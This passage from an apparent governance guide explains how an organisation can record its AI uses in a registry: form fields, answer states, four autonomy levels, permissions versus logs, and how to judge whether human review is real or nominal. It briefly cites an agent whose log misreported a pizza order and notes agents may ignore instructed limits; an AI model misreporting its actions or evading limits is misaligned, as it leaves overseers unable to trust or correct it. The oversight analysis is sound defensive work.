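A longer form takes more work every time somebody checks it. For 36 uses, 15 fields make 540 answers to keep current, and 62 fields would make 2,232.

Across the registries that Das and Guha studied, 61.5% of the fields were complete in every record, and 12.8% were complete in less than half. The US registry had 21 of the 23 fields they looked for and the lowest average completion, at 54.9%. Argentina's had five of the fields and Singapore's had eight, and both reached 100%. But the average US record still had 11 or 12 fields filled in, more than twice as many as a complete Argentine record. The US average may also be low partly because some questions, such as the one on appeals, apply to few entries. A registry can reach a high completion rate by including only easy questions, so completion rates alone are a bad reason to keep a form short.

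A better reason is that many questions serve some other purpose. In 2024, OMB asked agencies four questions about computing resources, including how long a project had waited for developer tools and whether there was a process for requesting computing power. About one in five of the entries covered by the questions reported no such process or no central way to obtain the equipment. These answers were probably useful to OMB, but it could have collected them in a separate survey. The Justice Department left all four blank in all 189 of its entries.

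Before adding a sixteenth field, the registry keeper could write down the search that would use it. For example, a search for every use that changes tenants' records and has no reviewer would need three fields. If nobody can think of a search, or of a person who would act on the result, the information can stay in the impact assessment or the contract.

Governments often try to combine the benefits of long and short forms by asking extra questions only about serious uses. OMB adds nine fields for high-impact uses, and Australia adds review dates for serious ones. Das and Guha suggest a small core for every entry (an identifier, the organisation, the stage and the date of the last update), with optional modules on subjects such as procurement, risk and human involvement.

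Asking extra questions only about serious uses works well for procurement but badly for review, because the person who decides whether a use is serious is often its owner. For example, the housing association's email filter sounds harmless. If it were sending some tenants' complaints to a folder that nobody opens, the association would be more likely to find out by asking who checks the filter than by asking its owner whether it was high-risk. Questions about actions and review therefore belong in the core. Questions about data sources, testing and appeals fit well in modules, because they take longer to answer and matter for fewer uses.

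### Fixed options and free text

The federal lists provide a rough test of fixed options, because OMB changed the format of some questions. In 2023 agencies described an AI system's technique in their own words, and 44.4% of entries had an answer. OMB didn't ask about technique in 2024. In 2025 agencies chose from a list, and 99.3% of entries had an answer. The 2024 and 2025 forms both offered options for how a system was developed, but OMB reworded them for 2025. Among entries that had to answer, blanks fell from about one in five to under 3%.

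Some of the improvement probably has other causes. Das and colleagues couldn't establish which questions were compulsory in 2023, so some agencies may have skipped the question on technique because it was optional. A single department can also change the totals. Among the uses that the study could match between 2024 and 2025, the Justice Department left a question about security approval blank every time in 2024 and answered it every time in 2025, although OMB had barely changed the wording. Something similar may have happened with the question on development.

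Using a list of techniques also meant losing some detail. In 2023, agencies named particular methods, such as regression or convolutional neural networks (a design often used to recognise images). In 2025 they could choose "classical machine learning" or "computer vision", which give much less detail about how a system works. This is a small loss for a registry meant to find missing review, but a similar loss in the field on what a system does without a person would be serious. "Takes actions" is easy to count, but a manager needs an entry like "books a contractor" to see what could go wrong.

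People can leave a free-text field blank or fill it without answering the question. One of the nine high-impact questions is entirely free text and asks what effects the use could have and how the agency identified them. In 2025, 44.9% of deployed high-impact entries left it blank. Many Justice Department entries answered questions about safeguards by saying that the owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices, which would be equally true of any system the department runs.

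A looser parallel comes from Australia, where agencies publish statements about their AI use in their own words. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 of them. Every statement discussed compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average, but only 41% defined what the agency meant by AI. The statements cover whole agencies and follow a government standard that encourages some of this content, but they still suggest that an open-ended question about governance will produce a lot of reassurance.

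Fixed options don't prevent empty answers either. OMB lists demographic variables, such as age and sex, and asks which ones a system uses. Among entries that had to include an answer, the share left blank fell from 57.6% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, but the number of entries that named any variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Many answers that named no variable gave a general assurance, such as that the system used one or more of the listed variables in compliance with federal law.

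The housing association should use fixed options for anything it wants to sort by, including status, the timing of review and the reviewer's powers. Where the details matter, it should add a one-line text field with a prompt that is hard to answer vaguely. "What was the last thing it did that nobody approved first?" will get a more useful reply than "Describe the system's functions". An "Other" option with a text box is also useful, because if several entries give the same reply, the list needs another option.

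### Blank, unknown, pending, not applicable and withheld

An empty cell in a spreadsheet can mean several things that call for different responses. The table uses the housing association's "Reviewer and timing" field as an example.

| Answer | What it means | What the keeper does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No one reviews the work | Asks whether that is acceptable |
| Blank | No one has answered | Asks the owner |
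| Unknown | The owner has looked and cannot tell | Checks the logs or asks the supplier |
| Pending | An answer or arrangement is due by a stated date | Returns on that date |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise, for a stated reason | Looks again if the use changes |
| Withheld | The answer exists, but this copy leaves it out | Looks in the full copy |

"Nobody" may be the most valuable answer in the reviewer field, and listing it as an option makes it a normal thing to report. Without that option, an owner who has no reviewer to name will probably leave the cell empty, and the most serious gap in the registry will look like an incomplete entry.

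Das and colleagues sorted the federal answers into six similar states: present, no, not applicable, blank, unknown and withheld. They had to write rules for recognising each one, because agencies had typed things like "n/a", "tbd", "null" and "Redacted for cybersecurity purposes" into the same columns. Some cells were still ambiguous. For one entry, NASA gave the stage as "In production", which was not one of the five permitted stages. The stage determined whether NASA had to report the use of personal information, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an answer was required. This happened even though OMB had made the stage question multiple choice, so the registry spreadsheet should reject any answer that isn't on its list of options.

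"Pending" needs its own option because a blank field doesn't show whether anyone is working on the answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks on potential effects in the 2025 file. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its risk management answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that didn't require them. Readers of the consolidated file could not have known which blanks the department would soon fill and which it would no longer have to.

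But "pending" is also an easy answer to give. The Justice Department reported that operator training was in progress in every entry for a deployed high-impact system. The Department of Homeland Security was already using a résumé screening tool when it stated in the tool's entry that an impact assessment would identify the potential effects. The housing association should therefore accept "pending" only with a date and the name of the person doing the work. If a system is already in use and its reviewer is listed as "pending", the manager should treat the use as unreviewed until someone fills in a name.

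"Not applicable" also needs a short reason, so that somebody else can disagree. An owner may choose it for a system that "only makes suggestions", even though staff follow every suggestion. "Unknown" deserves some encouragement, because an owner who admits to not knowing what a supplier's product can change shows the association where to look next. Owners will guess if the keeper treats "unknown" as a failure.

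"Withheld" is useful when the registry has more than one version. The housing association might let all staff read a version that leaves out how a fraud detection tool chooses cases. The UK guidance recommends redacting individual fields with a brief explanation rather than publishing nothing. The full copy should still contain the answer, so that "withheld" is never used for a field nobody filled in.

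These distinctions also affect how complete a field appears. In an invented registry of 50 entries, the volume field has 30 figures, eight answers of "unknown", four "pending", five "not applicable" and three blanks. Counting every cell that isn't blank makes the field 94% complete. But the question applies to only 45 entries, and 30 of those have a figure, which is 67%. The report should give the second percentage, with the numbers of unknown, pending and blank answers listed separately beside it.

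Blanks can also appear when the keeper adds a field to the form. Das and Guha distinguish information that a registry never requested from information that an organisation failed to provide, and a new field makes the first look like the second. If the association adds "Volume" next spring, every older entry will have an empty cell that its owner was never asked to fill in. The keeper can mark those cells "pending", with the date of each entry's next check, so that owners aren't blamed for the blanks.

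## Recording how much a system does without a person

The field "Does without a person" holds a fixed level, which the registry keeper can sort by, and a list of actions showing what that level means for the particular use. Four levels are enough for an organisation like the housing association, and someone with no technical background can tell them apart. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
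|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces information | Summarises complaints |
| 2 | Drafts an action that a person carries out | Drafts newsletters |
| 3 | Carries out single actions that someone can reverse | Moves email into folders |
| 4 | Carries out several linked actions, or any action that nobody can reverse | Books repairs |

An entry records the highest level of autonomy the system can reach, even if it seldom does. For example, an assistant that drafts fifty letters and sends one of them itself is recorded as a system that sends letters.

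Levels 2 and 3 differ in who performs the action. At level 2, a person acts on the draft, for example by sending the newsletter. From level 3 upwards, the software makes the change itself.

An approval step can make this distinction harder to see. If the repairs supervisor had to click "approve" before each booking, the agent would still make the booking, so it would stay at level 4 and the approval would go in the review field. The distinction matters because an approval step is often only a setting that somebody can switch off, while a system that could only draft would need new access before it could book anything.

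### Classifying four systems

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a device during surgery that predicts when a patient's blood pressure is likely to drop and alerts the clinicians. It is one of 36 real cases that Castellacci describes. The device is at level 1 because it only produces a warning, even though the patient is on an operating table. The level measures what a system does, and other fields in the registry record who could get hurt.

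A bureau of the US Department of the Interior uses GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, to help write and maintain its software. If a programmer decides which suggestions to use, this is level 2. Many coding assistants can now also edit files and run commands themselves. If the bureau turned on those features, the entry would move to level 3 or 4 even though the product was the same. According to Castellacci, the bureau adopted Copilot to cope with extra work after staff cuts, so it is worth asking how closely anyone reads the code.

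The association's repairs agent is at level 4. It sets the urgency of a request in the repairs system, then uses that urgency to book a contractor. For a while, someone could reverse either change separately, but a wrong urgency leads to a wrong booking, and whoever corrects the mistake has to find both. This is why linked actions share a level with irreversible ones. The booking also becomes irreversible once the contractor arrives.

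The Quick Disability Determinations model at the US Social Security Administration is harder to classify. It picks out claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can decide them quickly. The model is at level 1 if an employee reads its output and chooses which claims to take first, and at level 3 if software moves those claims into a faster queue. The description that Das and colleagues quote from the federal inventory doesn't make clear which happens, so the agency would have to look at the queue to find out.

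Neither level seems quite adequate for a triage tool. A person still decides every claim, but Das and colleagues point out that a triage tool affects outcomes before anyone reviews a case, because it determines which cases get a quick decision and which get scrutiny. Agencies classed almost half of the triage tools in the inventory as high-impact. A score that staff always follow can matter more than a filter that acts alone, and the four levels don't measure how much people rely on an output. A line in the list of actions, such as "staff take the claims it flags first", can partly make up for this.

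The registry also needs a rule for chatbots. Ask HMRC Online, the UK tax authority's digital assistant, handled 5.48 million interactions in 2024 and 2025, too many for anyone to have read the answers before taxpayers did. It makes sense to put a chatbot at level 1 if it only answers the person typing to it, and to count a message sent from the organisation's account as an action. Under that rule, the association's rent statement replies are at level 4, because nobody can unsend an email. Even a tool that only tells tenants their balance could send one tenant's balance to another, and a second email would not undo the mistake. The line between an answer and a message is somewhat arbitrary, so the keeper should write the rule down and apply it to every entry.

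### How the four levels compare with published scales

The best-known scale of automation comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) sets out ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and then always reports what it did (level 7), reports only if asked (level 8), or reports only when its own program calls for it (level 9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

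Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and gets help from the agent on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and work with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs consent. An *observer* watches the agent and can stop it.

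Both scales describe what is left for the person to do, so they combine what the system does with how the person supervises it. The table shows approximately where three of the association's arrangements fall on each scale.

| | Level in the registry | Review | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng, McDonald and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | 3 | Nobody | 8 | Observer, at most |
| Repairs agent now | 4 | Supervisor, after the booking | 7 | Observer |
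| Repairs agent if the supervisor approved each booking | 4 | Supervisor, before the booking | 5 | Approver |

On the 1978 scale, the email filter ranks above an agent that sends contractors to people's homes, because the agent's supervisor is told about each booking and nobody is told what the filter does. The two share a level on the 2025 scale. A manager sorting the registry by either scale could not tell which system was doing more than its reviewers could check. The repairs agent also drops two levels on the older scale once the supervisor starts approving bookings, although it has the same access to calendars as before. It would stay at the lower level even if the supervisor then approved every booking without looking.

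*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* comes closer to the four levels because it ranks systems by their rights. But it counts only the rights a system exercises without a person, so adding an approval step could still lower a system's rank while its access stayed the same.

There is still a good case for scales based on roles. People generally know their own role better than they know a product's permissions. A supervisor who can't say which calendars the agent writes to can probably say whether bookings wait for approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A designer choosing how often a capable agent should stop and ask needs to settle the user's role. And the harm a system can do depends on both its powers and its supervision, so a single combined level is convenient for deciding whether to buy or license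 the system.

A registry needs one field for the level of what a system can do and another for how people review it. The association can still borrow the role names for the review field, where "approver" and "observer" would make good options.

### Tools, spending, limits and reversibility

A level is a summary, so somebody should be able to check it against facts. The registry already lists the systems that an AI can reach, and IT marks each one "read" or "change". For any use with a "change" mark, the keeper should ask a few more questions and add the answers to the list of actions. IT's marks are a better basis for deciding when to ask than the owner's opinion of whether the use is serious. The answers below are for the repairs agent, and the figures are invented.

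| Fact | Repairs agent |
|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | Its own account, with access to tenants' messages, the repairs system and contractors' calendars |
| Can change | Urgency in the repairs system, visits in the calendars |
| Can spend | Yes, because each visit incurs a call-out charge |
| Limits | One visit per request, £200 per visit, 20 steps per request |
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, until the contractor arrives |
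| Can start other agents | No |

The account matters because an agent that works through an employee's login has all of that employee's access, and the logs will show its actions as the employee's. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems if IT grants that account only the access the work requires.

Owners can easily overlook spending. The head of repairs might say that the repairs agent spends nothing, because it has no bank card and approves no invoices, but the contractors it books will send bills. It is more useful to ask owners whether anything the system does commits the organisation to pay.

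Limits should cover totals as well as single actions. With a limit of £200 a visit and no daily limit, a fault that made 100 needless bookings overnight could commit the association to £20,000 without breaking any rule. The limit of one visit per request helps only if the agent can't open new requests. A limit on steps also helps when an agent gets stuck and keeps trying, since each attempt may change something.

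The entry should also state what enforces each limit. If the agent's instructions tell it not to book visits over £200, the model may misread or ignore them. A rule in the booking software that rejects such visits will work whatever the model does. Only limits enforced this way belong in the "Limits" row, though instructions to the model can go in the notes.

An action can usually be reversed only for a limited time. Someone can cancel a visit before the van arrives and restore a deleted file until the backup expires. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time. If the email filter puts a complaint in a folder that nobody opens, anyone could move it back, but the deadline for replying may have passed by the time they find it. An entry marked "reversible" should therefore include the date or event after which the action can't be undone. If nobody is likely to notice a problem before then,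 the keeper should treat the action as irreversible and the use as level 4.

The ability to start other agents should have its own line in the entry because it can multiply everything else a system does. If the repairs agent could create five helpers, and the software applied the 20-step limit to each one separately, the helpers alone could take 100 steps on a single request. The entry should state whether helpers share the parent's limits and whether they can receive access that the parent doesn't have.

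Organisations already seem to rely on limits of this sort. OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* summarises interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including AI developers, companies and public bodies. None reported using agents with unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where they could validate the results and where errors would do limited harm or could be reversed. Many let agents work alone up to a set point and then required a person's review or approval. The sample was small and interviewees were describing their own organisations, so the findings are better evidence of what practitioners think is prudent than of what their agents can access.

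### What the system may do, what the owner states and what the logs show

An entry's level can come from three sources, and they can disagree. The *permitted* level comes from the system's accounts and settings. The *declared* level is what the owner states in the registry. The *observed* level comes from activity logs or, if there are no usable logs, from a sample of the system's work.

Permissions are the best guide to what a system could do next, and logs are the best guide to what it has already done. The owner's declaration is weaker evidence on both points, but only the owner can say what the system is supposed to do. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a cancelled visit was an error or intended.

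| Disagreement | Likely reason | What the keeper does |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions go beyond the declaration | IT or the supplier granted broad access | Enters the permitted level and asks IT to remove access that nobody needs |
| Logs go beyond the declaration | An update added a function, or the owner never knew about it | Corrects the entry and tells the reviewer |
| Logs go beyond the known permissions | The list of permissions is wrong, or the system has another way in | Reports a possible security problem the same day |
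| Declaration goes beyond both | The owner is describing a planned feature or the supplier's brochure | Asks for the last real example |

Sorting should use the higher of an entry's permitted and observed levels, because a system may be able to do more than its logs show. A month without cancellations may only mean that no tenant's plans changed. Logs can also be incomplete, especially when the supplier keeps them or the agent shares a person's login.

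This rule makes many systems look more autonomous than they are in practice, because software often has far more access than it uses. An office assistant that can send email from any staff member's account would be at level 4 even if everyone used it only for drafts. If half the registry ends up at level 4, sorting by level won't help much. The association could remove the unused access, which is worth doing anyway. Where it can't, the entry can show both values, such as "4 permitted, 2 observed". Recording both also helps later, because the observed level can rise while the permissions stay the same, as people get used to an agent and give it more to do.

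A system's declaration can change even when the system doesn't. In the 2024 federal inventory, the Department of Veterans Affairs compared a system called Nediser to a radiology resident who writes draft reports for a senior radiologist to review, which clearly describes level 2. In 2025 the department wrote that Nediser "always requires human in the loop". Das and colleagues found no stated change to the system between the two. The new wording is much less informative because it describes only the supervision. It would also fit a level 4 agent that makes bookings while a supervisor clicks "approve" on each one.

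### The question that OMB dropped

In 2024, OMB asked whether the AI could "carry out a decision or action without direct human involvement" in a way that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. It asked this only about uses that could affect rights or safety. Das and colleagues report that more than 60% answered "no". The others may not all have answered "yes", since the form also let people answer "Other" and explain.

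Agencies had to say whether a system acted alone only if they classed it as affecting rights or safety. By Brookings' count, they classed 351 entries in the 2024 inventory that way, or 16.5%. The answers would therefore not have covered a system that acted widely on matters its agency considered minor.

The wording also made a "no" hard to interpret. It could mean that the system only produced scores or text, that a person approved its actions first, or that it acted alone but nothing it did was significant enough to count. A manager looking for missing review would want to treat these cases differently. For example, people may stop approving actions in the second case, but in the first there are no actions to approve. OMB's guidance for 2024 separated autonomy from human oversight when it explained what counted as AI. It covered systems that were fully, partially or not autonomous, and systems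 that operated with or without human oversight. But the form combined both in one question.

OMB's guidance for 2025 gives no reason for dropping the question. Unlike in earlier years, OMB did not publish the guidance, so outsiders also had less chance to spot the change in advance. FedScoop obtained a copy independently, according to its article *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

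A list of the rare "yes" answers would have been a good place to start looking for unreviewed systems. There are arguments for dropping the question, since it was ambiguous, covered few uses and mostly produced the same answer. But OMB could have split it in two instead, asking what the system can change by itself and who checks it.

The remaining questions are poor substitutes. OMB's 2025 form asks agencies to describe a system's outputs in their own words, and an agency can accurately answer "a risk score" without mentioning that the score triggers a payment freeze. For deployed high-impact uses, the form also asks whether there is a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The answer reveals little about autonomy, because an agent that works entirely alone could have an off switch and a system that only drafts letters might have no fail-safe.

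### Why "agentic AI" doesn't fill the gap

The 2025 form has an "agentic AI" option under "AI Classification", in a list of techniques that also includes classical machine learning, generative AI and computer vision. This option records which technique a system uses, so it doesn't replace the lost question.

OMB's guidance marks some questions "select all that apply" but marks the question about technique "multiple choice", so an agency apparently has to pick only one. Most current agents run on generative models, so the same system could reasonably be listed as either agentic or generative. Much older kinds of systems can also act alone. If a fraud model built with classical machine learning blocks payments automatically, the accurate answer is "classical machine learning", which wouldn't show that the model blocks payments without a person.

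Castellacci argues that agency is a way of deploying AI, in which a system works autonomously over several steps and uses tools. On this view, systems that predict, recognise images or generate text can all be agentic. When classifying federal entries by technology, Castellacci left out those labelled "agentic AI" because the label did not correspond to a single type of technology.

Definitions of "agentic" also differ. OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* uses the term for systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The repairs agent is at level 4, but it is a single agent doing short tasks, so it would probably not qualify, though a supplier might well describe it as agentic in a brochure.

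Counting the "agentic AI" entries in the classification column of the public 2025 file would be a poor way to measure how many federal systems act without a person. The count would leave out the automatic fraud model and any agent that its agency had labelled "generative AI". It could also include an agent that waits for approval at every step. Brookings reports, from interviews with federal employees, that some agencies listed the same tool for several offices under different AI classifications, so part of any change in the count from year to year could come from labelling.

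The housing association doesn't need the label "agent". If its board asks how many agents it has, the keeper can count the entries at levels 3 and 4. The count will include the email filter, which few people would call an agent, but the keeper can use the list of actions to explain why it was counted.

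## Recording who reviews the system's work

Organisations often describe their supervision of an AI system as "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere between the system's output and its effect. A reader learns almost nothing from the registry answer "human in the loop: yes", because it would be true of a supervisor who reads every booking and phones the tenant when something looks odd, and also of one who clicks "approve all" without reading any.

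The US federal inventory has many answers of this kind. Das and colleagues found that entries often named who could review or correct an output, but rarely explained how staff weighed it against other evidence. One Department of Homeland Security entry states that results "can only be utilized for investigative leads", without explaining how analysts judge a match. In other answers, errors go to a "manual resolution queue" handled by "authorized and trained personnel", with no details of how long the queue is or what the training covered.

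### Six questions about review

Das and colleagues recommend that agencies record when review occurs, what evidence reviewers receive, whether they can reject an output, and what training and time they have. Adding who does the review and how much of the work it covers gives the housing association a short list of questions. The example answers for the repairs agent are invented.

| Question | Vague answer | Repairs agent |
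|---|---|---|
| When does review happen? | "Throughout the process" | After the booking, before the visit |
| What share of items does it cover? | "As appropriate" | All of them |
| Who does it? | "The team" | Repairs supervisor and a deputy |
| What do they see? | "The output" | The tenant's message, the urgency and the visit |
| Can they reject it? | "They have oversight" | Yes, they can change the urgency, or move or cancel the visit |
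| How long do they have? | "Sufficient time" | Three hours a day each |

The form needs few additions. The "Reviewer and timing" field already covers who reviews, when and how much, and "Reviewer can" covers whether the reviewer can reject the work. The registry keeper can ask the other two questions only about systems at levels 3 and 4 and any output staff rely on to make decisions about tenants. The answers can go in a note.

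People filling in a registry are most likely to leave out what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The repairs agent could have the same problem. A reviewer who sees only "Plumber, Tuesday, routine" can't know that the tenant reported water coming through a light fitting.

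A log of the agent's steps is not always enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant, ordering a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. Where possible, reviewers should also see the result itself. For the association, that means seeing the contractor's calendar as well as the agent's account of what it booked.

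Reviewers should be able to stop the system as well as reject its individual outputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian industry department, recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, remove access to tools and undo actions. If the repairs supervisor can cancel visits one at a time but has to email the supplier to stop the agent, a fault could create bookings faster than the supervisor can cancel them.

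The federal form includes a question about training, but only for deployed high-impact uses. In the 2025 inventory, agencies reported established operator training for 18.1% of those uses, most of them at the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The real share may be higher, since the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank in every entry and the Justice Department always answered that training was in progress. Even where training was established, the entries didn't include what operators learned about interpreting or overriding the AI's output. It would be more useful for the association to ask whether the reviewer could do the job without the AI. A deputy who has never set the urgency of a repair will struggle to notice when the AI gets it wrong, even after a course on the software.

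### Checking every item, a sample or nothing

Companies seem to vary review by risk, at least in policy. In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 53% of respondents let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a human in the loop for most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Token Security sponsored the survey, and "human in the loop" is as vague there as it is in a registry.

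*Reviewing each item before it takes effect* makes sense when an error would be serious and hard to undo, and when there are few enough items for someone to read them properly. If the association used AI to draft notices to tenants who might lose their homes, a housing officer should read every one before it went out. But this kind of review slows the work down. A tenant with a burst pipe would have to wait for the supervisor to approve a plumber, and on a busy day the supervisor would be tempted to approve the whole queue without reading it.

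*Reviewing afterwards*, whether all items or a sample, is defensible when someone can still reverse the action by the time the reviewer reaches it. Checking the agent's bookings each morning works for visits later in the week, but not for an emergency plumber who came the previous evening. Organisations can also be slow to notice when agents go wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a separate survey in which respondents reported that detecting and responding to incidents took hours and even days. Zenity, another company selling security for agents, paid for the survey.

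*No review* is reasonable when errors do little harm and somebody would notice them anyway. For example, if a tool labels photos of finished repairs so that staff can search for them, a wrong label wastes a minute of somebody's time. *No review* isn't reasonable for the association's email filter, because staff may not notice a misfiled complaint in time.

A long run of clean checks can also justify stopping review. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of checking *n* random items and finding no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3 divided by *p*. So if the association can tolerate errors in 1% of photo labels, it should get about 300 clean checks before it stops. This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half, the association needs about 600. The evidence also applies only to the system that the reviewer checked,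 so it may not hold after an update.

It can also help to compare the time a check takes with the time an error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed financial statements drafted by AI. Its instructions put a full check at 27 minutes and a missed error at 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of statements had an error (27 ÷ 600). Suppose a sound check of a repair booking takes two minutes and a wrong booking wastes 100 minutes of staff and contractor time. Checking then saves time overall if more than 2% of bookings are wrong, or more than 4% if reviewers catch only half the errors. This calculation is fine for wasted visits, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to check reports of a gas leak.

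In the same experiment, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one of nine possible look-ups, 48% with three, and all of them with all nine. The reviewer was a model, not a person, but a quick check may still be useful, as long as the registry doesn't describe it as thorough.

In the registry, review means a check by a person, so a second AI system should not be entered in the reviewer field. Automated checks can be useful, but the association should list them with the system's other limits. Adding more AI checkers may also help less than expected. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes.

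### How the questions compare with a full template

The six questions are a much shorter version of the template for documenting human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The template grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It starts with the task, the AI system, the people using it and the organisation around them, then covers three layers of oversight. *Real-time* oversight corrects individual outputs, *systemic* oversight looks for patterns over time and changes the system, and *compliance* oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

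The template has eight boxes for each layer. Four cover the oversight task, the technology that supports it, the people who do it and how the organisation arranges it. The other four cover how those people monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene. An organisation that used all three layers would have 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 boxes to fill in for each use, most of them with several prompts. For the association's 36 uses, that would be 1,008 boxes.

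The six questions deal almost entirely with real-time oversight. The answers would show that the supervisor can cancel a booking, but not who would notice if the agent had been getting damp reports wrong for three months, or who would then have the agent changed. The template also covers how the monitoring tools could fail, which the registry doesn't.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly across two designated overseers. The association's two repairs reviewers could easily have the same problem, because each might assume the other had looked at a booking. Giving odd-numbered requests to one and even-numbered requests to the other would fix it.

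In these trials, the template helped people think through an arrangement, but nobody measured whether reviewers caught more errors afterwards. Gaube and colleagues also found that detailed answers required people with different kinds of expertise, which a small organisation may not have. The association could use the full template for the few level 4 systems that affect tenants most, link to it from those systems' entries, and use the six questions for everything else.

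### Eighteen seconds per request

Reviewers may have too little time to check the repairs agent's work, even though its answers look good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 1,200 requests a day, and the supervisor and the deputy each have three hours a day for review. That leaves 18 seconds per request to read the tenant's message, judge the urgency, look at the booking and decide whether to change it.

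If a sound check takes two minutes, the two reviewers can cover 180 requests a day, or 15%. The general formula is:

share covered = (reviewers × minutes each) ÷ (items × minutes per sound check)

For the repairs agent, this is (2 × 180) ÷ (1,200 × 2) = 0.15.

The keeper can estimate how long a sound check takes by timing a few careful, unhurried ones. A rough figure is enough, because even at one minute per check the reviewers would cover only 30% of requests. Checking every request at two minutes each would take 40 hours a day, which would require 14 people with three hours each.

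The entry states that people review every booking, but they can't be doing so properly. This is *nominal review*, meaning review that the registry records but that cannot be happening as described. Review can be nominal because reviewers lack the time to do it, the evidence to spot an error, or the authority to correct one. The supervisor and the deputy may be working hard and still be unable to do what the entry describes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when output keeps exceeding the capacity to review it, particularly where anyone can easily add to the volume and the number of reviewers grows slowly.

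Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the work exceeds it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The association could also keep the same hours and describe the review accurately, as "a sample of 180 a day, after the booking".

A random sample of that size is a reasonable way to find repeated faults, but it offers little protection to an individual tenant. Suppose that 24 of the day's bookings are wrong. The sample would contain three or four of them on average, so about 20 would go unchecked. But if an update made the agent treat broken boilers as routine, and this affected 20 bookings a day, there would be about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup>) that the day's sample included at least one of them. Even if reviewers noticed only half of the errors they looked at, they would have a 79% chance of catching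 the fault on the first day.

The association might do better by reviewing the riskiest requests first. If 100 requests a day mention gas, electrical faults, flooding or a vulnerable tenant, checking all of them before the agent books anything would take 200 minutes. The remaining 160 minutes would cover 80 of the other 1,100 requests, or about 7%. The association would then need two entries, because it would review the two groups differently.

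It matters who or what picks the 100 for review. If the agent does, a gas leak it has mistaken for a dripping tap won't be included. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. A plain list of words such as "gas" and "sparks", applied to the tenant's original message, would be cruder than the agent's judgement but wouldn't share its mistakes. The random sample of the other requests would help show what the list missed.

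### Two signs from the logs

The capacity check shows whether the stated review is possible, but not whether it happens. If the reviewers' software keeps a log, the *rejection rate* (the share of items they change or refuse) and the *time per decision* can help show whether it does.

A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before it runs commands, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem willing to object when there is something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts.

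But a low rate can also mean that the system is good. If 99% of the repairs agent's bookings are right, an excellent reviewer would reject 1%. A high rate can mislead too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use AI, describes studies in which judges often overrode the recommendations, but only some judges did better than the algorithm. The rejection rate doesn't distinguish good rejections from bad ones. If 20 of 1,000 bookings are wrong, one reviewer could reject exactly those 20, while another rejects two of them and 18 that were fine. Both would reject 2%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends looking separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs, which requires knowing which outputs were incorrect.

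The time per decision is most useful when it is implausibly short. Nobody can read 400 bookings in ten minutes, so a log showing 400 approvals in that time is good evidence that the review was nominal. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a booking may have been open on the screen while the reviewer was at lunch. A few long interruptions can also raise the average when most approvals took one second, so the keeper should look at the median and the shortest times as well.

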